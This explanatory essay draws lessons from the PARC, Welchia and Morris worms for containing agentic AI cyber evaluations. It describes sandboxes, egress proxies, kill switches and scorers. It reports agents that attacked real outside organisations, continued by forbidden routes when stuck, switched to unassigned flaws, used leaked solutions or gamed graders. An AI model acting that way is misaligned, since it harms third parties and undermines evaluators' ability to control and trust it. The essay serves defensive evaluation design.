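# What accidental spread of malicious code teaches about containing agentic AI evaluations

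## Accidental spread and how cyber evaluations are contained

Some computer programs have spread further than their writers intended. A few began as experiments and others as weapons against a single victim. In 2026, something related happened with AI agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own and use tools such as a command line. Agents undergoing cyber evaluations reached and attacked real systems belonging to organisations that had no part in the tests. A cyber evaluation measures how well an agent can find and exploit security weaknesses, often with some of the model's safeguards switched off.

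Earlier escapes of code can teach something to the people who run cyber evaluations, though the comparison is not exact. A worm does what its author wrote on every machine, while an agent chooses each step in light of the last. But in both cases somebody decided beforehand how far the effects could go, and relied on that decision. Containment is everything that should keep the effects of a program or agent inside a chosen boundary, and the assumptions behind it can be compared across forty years of otherwise very different software.

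### The vocabulary of spread and containment

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. A typical worm might find an unprotected mail server, install itself there and start looking for the next one. IEEE's reference page *Worm* distinguishes worms from viruses, which have to attach themselves to an existing program or file to spread.

The payload is the part of a malicious program that does its intended work, as distinct from the part that spreads it. In a worm that locks people's files and demands money, the payload is the code that locks the files. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by how they find targets, how they travel and what activates them, and treats payloads separately. This separation is useful because a worm with no payload can still do harm, since its copies use up computing and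 network capacity. It also helps explain how a maker can restrict the payload to one victim while the worm spreads wherever it can.

A worm or an agent often needs an exploit to get into a machine. An exploit is a way to use a software flaw for an attack. If a file crashes a video player, for example, the crash reveals a flaw, and an exploit for that flaw could be a file that makes the player run the attacker's commands. A flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker knows about it is called a zero-day, and no update is available to fix it.

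The basic defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code or an agent, such as a temporary Linux machine that evaluators delete after the test. Evaluators build sandboxes from containers or virtual machines. A container is a walled-off part of an operating system and, as CyberDefenders' *Containerization* explains, shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the machine it runs on, called the host. An agent that takes over the kernel from inside a container has therefore taken over the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both when it tested whether agents could break out of containers. As AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes, each container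 sits inside a hardened virtual machine, which still holds an agent that gets out of the container.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. A factory controller with no cable or radio link to the office is air-gapped, and data moves between them only when a person carries it, say on a memory stick. Egress is network traffic leaving an environment, or a path that allows it, such as an agent's request to a public website. A complete air gap is awkward when an agent needs to install software partway through a task. Many evaluators therefore use a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes need not contact the internet directly. When an agent requests a Python library, the proxy gets it from the public registry. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes a research environment built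 this way, in which engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container. This design reduces egress, but the proxy is still connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

A kill switch is a mechanism that stops a program or agent. The maker can build it into the program, as with a worm that quits when it finds a certain file, or an operator can trigger it from outside, as with a command that ends every run of an evaluation at once.

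These barriers do not substitute for one another. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (what the agent may use), host (whether it can break out onto the underlying machine) and network (what it can reach). An agent in a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection has strong host isolation but no network isolation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

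Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws that maintainers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers), and 193 in the Linux kernel. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

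A run starts with a task prompt that briefly describes the environment and the objective. The agent also gets the vulnerable program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the fix, which would reveal the cause of the flaw. The agent has two hours to turn the triggering input into a working exploit.

The agent works from an attacking machine, which in ExploitGym is a container with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the agent program in the container sends it requests and carries out the commands that come back. AISI explains that in Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, the controlling program also stays outside the sandbox and passes each command into it. In both setups, the sandbox confines the effects of the commands but does not contain the model.

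Outgoing traffic from ExploitGym's attacking machine passes through an egress proxy, a server that checks each request against a list of permitted addresses. The list covers the standard package repositories for Ubuntu and Python and the tools for building V8, and the proxy blocks everything else. Wang and colleagues restricted access to reduce security risks and to keep agents from finding answers by web search.

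The target machine is a separate container, or a virtual machine for kernel tasks, that runs the vulnerable program with few privileges. The agent can send it input any number of times and can ask a controlling server to reset it. The system generates a new value, called the flag, and stores it on the target where the agent cannot reach it by legitimate means. An agent that submits the correct flag has run code with privileges it should not have had.

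The scorer comes next, and in the simplest design it only compares strings. In the worked example in AISI's guide to Inspect, an answer passes if the flag appears in it. Such a scorer gives the same mark to every route, including one that nobody intended. ExploitGym adds a second stage, in which another AI agent reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 were through the assigned flaw. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually come across a stronger one nearby and switched to it. More rarely, it judged the assigned flaw unusable and looked for an entirely new way in. All this happened inside the exercise and broke none of its rules, but it makes it hard to maintain that an agent will keep to the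 path its evaluators had in mind.

The judging stage depends on the transcript, which records the agent's commands, their results and often its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). Transcripts can also reveal cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool that searches them for it, and found agents that had used leaked solutions or gamed the grader. If people read a transcript only after the run, they can learn what the agent did but are too late to prevent it.

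DeepRed, another benchmark, by Hájek, Vízner and colleagues, connects the attacking machine to the target over a private network and makes web search optional. Google DeepMind's capture-the-flag set, as documented in Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, gives a model ten runs at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any run succeeds. This suits measuring ability, but it also gives rare behaviour ten chances to appear.

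Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes AISI's range "The Last Ones", in which an agent must steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. The attack takes 32 steps in 9 milestones, and a run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) sets tighter limits of 150 steps for attacks on web applications, 500 steps for attacks that move between internal machines, and two hours for any task. Higher limits give a truer picture of what a model can do, but they also allow more decisions that no person reviews before they take effect.

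### Why evaluators remove safeguards

Developers protect their public models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous hacking activity. With those filters on, an evaluation mostly measures the filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The filters blocked it before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past reconnaissance. A developer learns little from that result about how strong its safeguards must be. OpenAI says it tests without the filters for this reason, since it needs to know the model's underlying ability to design the safeguards.

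With the classifiers switched off, a model still keeps whatever reluctance it acquired in training. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of 898 tasks on safety grounds and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23, which is too few to plan containment around. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without the deployed safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. The sandbox and the network rules then have to stop harmful actions that the classifiers might have blocked in the public version of the same model.

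Internet access is a more contested choice. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations are supposed to run without it, and the model is told so in its prompt. AISI has sometimes allowed it on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that access lets agents download tools and reproduces the conditions of a capable human attacker, who would certainly be online. This is a fair argument, since an agent without the usual tools may look weaker than it is. But access can also spoil the measurement if the agent can find a published solution by searching. Running without a classifier and having internet access are also riskier together, because the agent then has a path to systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

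Evaluators face pressure to make tests realistic partly because models quickly outgrew the easy ones. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges and added more benchmarks as its models improved. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

### Three ways of exceeding intent

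The simplest kind of overreach is an experiment that spreads too far. The maker wanted the program to copy itself, but to fewer machines, more slowly, or with less effect on each. One example is the Morris worm of 1988, which the hacker glossary's entry *worm* describes as a "benign" program that got out of control. The boundary that fails is usually one the maker wrote into the program.

A targeted weapon that reaches others is a different case, because its maker intended harm, but only to the target. A payload that activates only on the intended machine limits the damage elsewhere, but it does not stop the code from spreading to other machines. The effects are also hard to predict. According to the National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, while the reverse is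 true of an attack with bombs. A planner who knows what the code does to its target may therefore still miss most of the important effects.

An agent can overreach while doing the job it was given. Every exercise has a scope, a rule that sets which systems and actions are permitted. The sandbox that restricts the agent seldom enforces that rule exactly. If the sandbox allows more than the scope does, an agent that gets stuck on the permitted route can continue by a forbidden one, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a fitting term because a genie grants a wish as worded.

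This last kind of overreach does not require self-copying. Anthropic reported that Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations, although it did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape the test environment in any of the three incidents. Because one agent with one open connection is enough, defences that look for copies multiplying across a network would miss this kind of overreach.

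The evaluators have an advantage over a worm's author. A released worm runs on other people's machines, beyond its author's control, while an agent of the kind described above stops when its operator cuts it off from the model. But anything the agent has already left on outside systems stays there, such as stolen data, a new account, or malicious code that someone else may run.

### Four questions for every case

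We can compare cases as different as a runaway experiment and an AI agent on the wrong network by asking the same four questions about each.

The boundary that the people in charge assumed may have been a limit on copying, the lack of a network cable, a list of permitted addresses or just a sentence in a prompt. Often nobody wrote it down, so it has to be inferred from what surprised them.

How to repair a failed boundary depends on whether the barrier had a flaw, somebody configured it wrongly, or it was planned but never built.

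Who noticed an incident matters because the maker, a victim and an unconnected researcher see different things. The date of the first warning and the date someone understood it both matter, because a system can raise an alarm days before anyone acts.

Operators sometimes stopped the spread with a mechanism that existed for that purpose. In other cases, the damage ended without any containment having worked, because an outsider refused to cooperate or the program ran out of machines it could infect.

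## The Xerox PARC worm and Welchia

Engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote worms to put idle computers to work. Two decades later, somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm and tried to repair the flaw it had used to get in. Both programs caused trouble mainly by spreading rather than through what they did on the machines they reached.

### A worm that asked permission

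PARC had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many were unused at night and ran a memory test. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an attempt to use these machines together as if they were one computer with a hundred processors.

Their worm was a single program spread over several machines. Each copy, called a segment, stored the number of machines the worm should occupy. To fill a vacancy, a segment went up through the network addresses, starting from its own, and checked whether each machine was idle. A machine running the memory test counted as idle. Altos routinely restarted over the network, so the segment instructed the machine to do this but load the worm instead of the usual program. The machine fetched the file and became a new segment.

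The segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting for too long, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. Users who wanted a machine back restarted it, and the worm moved to another.

The worm programs didn't need an exploit to spread. Nobody could force an Alto to restart from the network, so each machine had to accept the request. People sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle machine, so Shoch and Hupp protected users' files by leaving out any code for operating a disk. They never found a case of a worm trying to write to one.

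### The overnight failure

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise its control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had apparently crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the machine ran briefly until the worm took it over and crashed it again.

Shoch and Hupp never confirmed the cause, but they suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. Such a copy would load onto an idle machine and crash it. The worm, still one segment short, would then look for another idle machine and crash that one too. The limit on the worm's size didn't prevent this, because it counted only live segments and every new segment died.

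The building was large, some machines were in locked rooms, and nothing showed which ones were still running a segment. Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program could send a special packet across the network that made every running segment stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent the packet, and all worm activity stopped.

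The worm left 100 crashed machines around the building. A crashed Alto could not use the network, so someone had to restart each one in person. The stop message had ended the spread but had not repaired the machines. Unlike cutting an AI agent off from its model, it also worked only if the worm's surviving segments were running well enough to act on it.

### What Shoch and Hupp concluded about growth

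Shoch and Hupp called controlling growth the biggest problem in managing a worm. If a worm was too quick to declare a segment dead, one lost packet might cause it to add a replacement for a segment that was still running. Worms that reacted too slowly shrank and died out.

Network faults could also make a worm grow. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement. When the repeater is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each. A link that carries messages in only one direction can cause similar problems. In both cases, each segment follows its instructions correctly but acts on wrong information.

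Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. They programmed any segment that kept having trouble receiving messages from the others to treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. Shoch and Hupp admitted that they still did not fully understand the unstable growth.

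The watcher is the part most worth copying in an AI evaluation. It moved enforcement of the limit from the worm, which had exceeded it, to a separate program that did not rely on the worm's incorrect information about the network.

Even a worm that was working correctly could overload servers. One worm tested network connections on as many as 120 machines. At the end of a test, all of them needed to reload the memory test from the same few servers, which could not handle so many requests at once. Shoch and Hupp made each machine wait a roughly random time before requesting it. They could do that because they knew the network and how many machines were on it.

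### Welchia's repair

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a month earlier, Microsoft had issued a software update, or patch, that fixed the flaw, but many people had not installed it. On 18 August security companies reported a second worm that used the same flaw, and named it Welchia or Nachi.

According to the security company F-Secure, Welchia looked for a running copy of Blaster, shut it down and deleted its file. It then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Its code contained a hidden note in which the author expressed love for a wife and baby and wrote "2004 will remove myself".

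Welchia repaired computers poorly. It could fetch the patch in only four language versions. Microsoft warned in *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave a computer open to the same flaw and cause problems when its owner tried to install the real patch. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, add that Welchia opened a backdoor, a hidden way into the machine. In their view, it patched computers to avoid infecting them twice and to remove a competing worm that made them unstable. The expiry date and the note point to a more innocent motive. But the worst disruption came from Welchia's search for new machines, and would have been the same whatever the author wanted.

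### How the search overloaded networks

Before attacking an address, Welchia sent it a ping, a short message used to check whether a machine is there. In a post on NANOG's mailing list for North American network operators (2003), an engineer reported that infected machines were each sending more than 500,000 pings an hour, or about 140 a second.

Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) explains how Welchia's traffic disrupted networks. On some settings, a router does extra work for the first packet to each new destination, and Welchia kept sending packets to new destinations. The router also sent back an error message for each of the many addresses that did not exist. Routers, switches and firewalls slowed down or ran out of memory. Cisco warned that blocking the worm's traffic could also disable network monitoring and stop internet phones from starting up.

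Blaster had scanned slowly and with ordinary traffic. Weaver and Ellis judge that Welchia disrupted networks far more than the worm it was removing.

### Who suffered

Welchia forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country and affected its call centre in Toronto, according to Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* (2003). In Kentucky, it interfered with the state computers that handled vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. An official there told CBS News, in *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, that the worm did nothing "real harmful" to a PC, but that its scans could slow a workstation until it was as useless as one that was switched off.

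Welchia is hardest to defend in the US Navy's case. The Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster, so Blaster wasn't a problem there. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch and planned to install it that week. Then Welchia got in and nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). A Navy captain called it a sort of inadvertent denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable by flooding it.

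Some of the harm came from precautions. In September the State Department's system for checking visa applicants against records of suspected terrorists and criminals was unavailable from noon to 9 p.m., so no visas could be issued during that time. CBS News attributed the outage to an infection in *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*. A spokeswoman later told IT World Canada, in *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, that Welchia had never infected the system and that the department had quarantined the system for safety.

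Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, notes that cash machines typically sit on private networks, but worms can still get in through undocumented internet connections, which such networks often have, or on infected laptops. The infected machines' scanning set off the institutions' intrusion detection systems, which automatically cut the machines off.

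Welchia stopped working once a computer's clock reached 2004. Lewinski (2004), a network operator, wrote in mid-January that the worm had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows on his network and was now basically dead. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30% of the infected machines, and that the worm had removed itself from the rest as they restarted after 1 January. These rough figures from two operators suggest that the expiry date removed more infections than four months of manual cleanup. The date did not help Air Canada or the Navy, because the worm's author had set no limit on its traffic before it expired.

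Both worms did harm by spreading, contrary to the assumption that a harmless payload makes the spread harmless. The PARC worm that crashed 100 machines had almost no payload, as it was only testing its own control mechanism. Welchia's payload was a botched repair, and its search for more machines to repair brought down networks that Blaster had not affected. An evaluator can make a similar mistake by judging the danger of a test from its goal. Retrieving a flag from a practice machine is harmless, but that goal doesn't limit which systems an agent may probe along the way.

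### The case for beneficial worms

People had argued for useful self-copying programs before Welchia. Fred Cohen, a pioneer of computer virus research, wrote *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* in 1991. According to USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, he had in mind "maintenance viruses" that would delete old files, free disk space and check for errors. Rapoza's *Up With Good Worms* (2003) suggested using worms to patch security holes, four months before Welchia did so.

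The argument for using worms to install patches starts from a real problem. Many people never install patches themselves, and their infected machines go on to attack others. A worm can reach these machines even when their owners ignore the warnings. If Van Dussen's estimate is even roughly right, the owners of most machines infected with Welchia did nothing about it for months, which supports the proponents' view that many people won't act.

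One reply is that the owners never agreed. A security strategist quoted by IT World Canada compared Welchia to a burglar who breaks into a house and then installs an alarm. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier connects consent to design. Good installation software offers choices, adapts to the machine, is easy to stop or remove, and keeps track of what it has installed where. Each of these features makes a worm harder to spread. This is a strong objection because even a skilled worm author can't remove it. But consent is not enough, because the worm at PARC crashed Altos that had accepted it.

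A well-meant worm also puts load on machines and networks. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, observed that most of the damage from viruses consisted of lost time and resources, which a well-meant program can waste as easily as a malicious one. Slower scanning would reduce the load, but the worm would then arrive too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between a malicious worm and an equally fast counter-worm among 300,000 vulnerable machines. When the counter-worm started after only 30 machines had been infected, it protected fewer than 3% of the vulnerable machines in the median run. Even if both worms started together, the counter-worm would be expected to save only half, and a slower one would save fewer.

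Nobody has tested the worm on the machines it will reach, either. Administrators test patches because patches sometimes break things, but a worm's author has little reason to be as careful with strangers' computers. If installing a patch means restarting a critical system, the restart may do more damage than the infection would have. Delaying a patch can also do harm. The Navy captain said afterwards that he wished the patch had gone out two days earlier, but the Navy could have done that with its own tools, without a worm.

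Weaver (2003) hoped that the Navy outage would be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms, but in 2005 the security researcher Dave Aitel presented a "controlled worm" for companies to use on their own networks, which members of the funsec mailing list (2005) discussed. This version deals with the consent problem and would spread only where a token, a server or a map of permitted addresses allowed it. Weaver and Ellis object that private networks reuse the same addresses. A laptop could carry the worm into another organisation's network, where every address it found would still be on the map. Lists of permitted addresses in an AI sandbox have the same weakness if they identify systems by address rather than by owner.

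Weaver and Ellis's alternative is patch management, in which the owner installs a small program on each computer to receive updates from a central server. The updates reach only those computers, and nothing has to search for them. The Navy ended its own outbreak in much this way. *Navy investigates NMCI's Welchia outbreak* (French, 2003) reports that the Navy pushed the new antivirus update to all its workstations as soon as one existed, and contained the infection very quickly. This works for an organisation that controls its machines, but it does little for home computers that nobody manages, where supporters of good worms had their best case that something was needed.

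## The Morris worm of 1988

Fifteen years before Welchia, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm that spread across the internet overnight. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly used for research. Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he programmed it to limit its copies. The limit failed, and copies piled up on the infected machines until some could run nothing else. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford calls the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

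### What Morris wanted

Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's decision on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

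People who had only the code to go on were less sure of Morris's motive. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, studied reconstructions of the program within weeks. In *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), he found nothing in it that destroyed files or sent private data anywhere and judged it benign in intent, but he also found that its author had worked hard to make it difficult to track and stop. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), he criticised people who excused the worm as a prank or harmless experiment, because they were also guessing at the motive. He added that Cornell's inquiry had found comments in Morris's code that hinted at something more sinister. The inquiry called Morris's actions unethical, and Cornell suspended him for at least a year.

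Spafford also repeated a second-hand claim that Morris had told staff at Carnegie Mellon University about one of the flaws more than a year earlier. If so, Morris knew of a way to report a flaw without breaking into anything. His defenders could answer that the flaw was still there in November 1988. Whatever his motive, the evidence fits someone who meant to enter strangers' computers and stay there, but not to overload them.

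### How the worm spread

The worm had four ways into a computer. It exploited flaws in two programs, one that handled mail and one that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords, and it used a feature that let people move between trusted computers without typing a password. Once installed, a copy collected the addresses of other machines and tried to infect them.

The worm could run only on VAX and Sun 3 computers that used versions of Unix. Ohio State University escaped infection because, as far as anyone knew, all its machines were of other types.

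Logs at Cornell show the worm running by about 5 p.m., and it had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. Unix machines report their load as the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. A machine linking two networks would normally have a load below 10 late in the evening, but around midnight one at the University of Utah reached 100. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed.

### The limit on copies

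Each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same machine by trying to contact it through a channel inside the machine. If another copy answered, the two exchanged random numbers, and the sum determined which one would quit. The remaining copy then waited for another to arrive. If this had worked every time, each machine would have ended up with one copy.

Morris saw that an administrator could defeat the check by writing a decoy that answered as if it were a copy of the worm, which would make real copies quit. He therefore made one copy in seven, chosen at random, skip the check and keep running. Spafford called these copies "immortal", although restarting the machine still removed them. The Second Circuit describes a slightly different rule, in which the worm copied itself every seventh time it received the answer "yes".

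Morris relied on restarts to clear away extra copies of the worm. People typically shut a computer down every week or two, and he expected that too few copies would arrive in between to matter.

Suppose that a machine already has one copy of the worm and 70 more arrive. On average, a seventh of them skip the check:

70 × 1/7 = 10

Ten of the 70 new copies stay on the machine. Each of the other 60 meets an existing copy and one of the two quits, so the number of copies doesn't rise. The machine ends up with about 11 copies, ten more than Morris wanted.

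This calculation is a simplification. Because the worm applied the rule at random, the number of extra copies would usually be between 7 and 13. It would be higher if some checks failed or if losing copies were slow to quit, and lower if someone restarted the machine. The calculation also takes the 70 arrivals as given, but arrivals sped up as the worm spread. A machine with ten copies attacked its neighbours more often than a machine with one, and the neighbours' copies attacked it in return.

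The same arithmetic shows how far off Morris's expectation was. A machine restarted once a week could receive no more than seven arrivals a week if it was to collect only one extra copy. According to Spafford's chronology of the night, a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempted infections between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. At that rate, seven copies would arrive in 14 minutes. A machine vulnerable to the worm probably received fewer, because each copy stopped attacking a machine after infecting it. But even at a tenth of that rate, seven copies would have arrived in less than two and a half hours.

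A smaller fraction would have slowed the buildup of extra copies but not stopped it, because nothing limited how many copies could arrive. If one copy in 70 had skipped the check, the extra copies would have built up ten times more slowly.

### Faults in the check

The check itself also had faults. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, describe one in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). When several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, all of them looked for an existing copy and found none. Each then tried to become the copy that answered later arrivals, but only one could. The others stopped checking and kept running, and no later copy could detect them.

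The worm's check for other copies also had time limits, which copies often missed on a busy machine. Each failed check left another copy running, which slowed the machine further and made the next check more likely to fail.

A copy that lost the exchange of numbers quit only after it had finished collecting addresses to attack and made a round of password guesses. Any copy that had been running for 12 hours erased its record of the machines it had already infected, so it could attack them all again.

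Spafford blames another fault, a loop that sent each copy to infect nearby machines whenever it found nothing to infect further away. But in the same analysis he describes an error that stopped this route from working, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed.

He considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing faults. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed. The arithmetic suggests that the rule alone could have made copies pile up, even if the check had worked perfectly.

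Most of these faults left the copy running when something went wrong with the check. At PARC, by contrast, a worm segment that kept having trouble receiving messages shut itself down. Morris's design suited someone more worried about losing his worm than about having too many copies. AI evaluations should use the PARC default, so that a run ends if its monitoring system stops responding.

Spafford thought the limit suggested that the author had misunderstood how the worm would grow, not that he didn't care. The code also looked as if its author had barely tested it. Cornell's mail logs do show tests of one of the worm's ways into a machine, starting on 19 October. But testing the worm's growth would have required a whole network of spare machines, and Spafford concedes this would not have been simple.

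The overload at least made people notice the worm within hours. If the limit had worked, the worm might have stayed on thousands of machines much longer before anyone found it.

### How many machines

The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers dates from the evening of 3 November, when two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied MIT's percentage to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10% was "a pure guess".

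No official body counted the infected machines. *Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), notes that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and estimated a total of 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5% of machines also comes to fewer than 3,000. The bottom of the Harvard range looks too low, though, because a message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus, which would be more than 1,250 at one university. The evidence supports only a rough total in the low thousands.

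Estimates of the cost are even less reliable. The Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million, but NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, which together exceed the lower figure. *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), a trade magazine article, gave a figure of $96 million. GAO attributes the losses mainly to computing and staff time, as the worm destroyed no data.

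### The warning that arrived two days late

Morris soon realised that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected. He could not stop it because he had not built in a stop command. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, and at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday 3 November Sudduth sent an anonymous message to a mailing list about internet technology. Sudduth warned that a virus might be loose, gave three steps for stopping it, and ended by saying he hoped it was a hoax.

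The message gave a way to close the second software flaw when nobody fighting the worm had one yet. A researcher at Berkeley worked out that flaw at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his email for more than 12 hours. Staff at Purdue worked it out at 6 p.m., but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the campus. At 7:37 p.m., 16 hours after Sudduth sent his message, someone at the University of Rochester sent out an explanation that got through.

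Sudduth's message had stopped at a relay, a computer that passes mail between networks. It arrived there at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday. According to the routing record that Eichin and Rochlis print, it reached the mailing list's computer late on Friday night, California time, and MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, a little over 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. Eichin and Rochlis describe delays of 20 hours and 6 hours, but they seem to have overlooked the dates and time zones in the record.

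The Second Circuit attributed the delay to a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis think the relay was probably offline for most of the crisis, which fits the record better, since the message spent nearly 47 of its 50 hours at the relay. Many sites, including some that passed on mail for others, had turned off their mail programs to keep the worm out. This was a poor defence, because the worm had other ways in and the shutdowns cut off the instructions for removing it. According to a notice at MIT's Media Lab, the lab would keep refusing outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

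It is hard to say how much prompt delivery would have helped. The worm had been loose for about ten hours by then, and administrators might have ignored an anonymous message from a made-up address. But those who followed its advice could have closed both flaws early that morning. The lesson for stopping an AI agent is that the stop order and the warning to outsiders should not depend on a network that the incident may disable.

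### How universities stopped it

At 5:54 a.m. on Thursday, Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a repair for the mail program. He also suggested a stopgap that prevented the worm from installing itself, however it got in. Some sites applied only the repair. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines with the repaired mail program. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the repair was not enough on its own, but had not announced it. Berkeley sent out repairs for both flaws that evening, but the files were damaged in transit, and many sites did not receive working copies until Friday.

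Administrators also worried that the worm might have secretly altered files or left something behind to do damage later. To find out, they had to read the program, but they had it only in machine code, the form that a processor runs. Teams at MIT and Berkeley worked through the night to turn it back into something a programmer could read. MIT's team gave each of the program's routines to a different person. MIT's team finished at about 5 a.m. on Friday, and Berkeley's finished at 9 a.m. The worm contained no instructions for destroying data.

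The MIT team also infected a computer on purpose to watch what the worm did. They considered disconnecting the test machines completely, but their workstations relied on other computers for files and address lookups. Building a system that could work alone would have taken time, and they didn't think the risk was great enough to justify it. Although they were experts who knew the program was built to spread, they put the test machines behind a device that only partly isolated them from the rest of the network. The worm soon tried to reach every gateway, or link to another network, that the infected machine knew about. Eichin and Rochlis recall that this felt "quite scary and beyond our control". Evaluators accept a similar risk for convenience when they give an agent's sandbox access to a package server.

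The people fighting the worm disagreed about whether to disconnect from the internet. Eichin and Rochlis agree that complete disconnection was easy and stopped the worm at a site. But they argue that sites which disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and others, because they could neither receive repairs nor report what they had found. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could exchange results. GAO similarly concluded that disconnecting worked in the short run but delayed news of the repairs. This is a good argument for staying connected when the fix has to come from outside, but it has less force for an AI evaluation, where the people who can end the run already control it.

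The MIT and Berkeley teams refused to publish the readable code they had produced, because someone could have added a few destructive lines and released the worm again before everyone had repaired their machines. Spafford thought secrecy could only delay this. By 8 December he knew of at least 11 reconstructed versions, and he argued that administrators and software makers needed the details to protect themselves. He and the MIT team published detailed descriptions of the worm without its full source code.

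Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, and most machines were back on the internet by the following Tuesday. Monitors still recorded infection attempts in early December.

### What the court held on intent

The government prosecuted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The section it used covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. GAO had warned that nobody had yet tried the Act on a case like this. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

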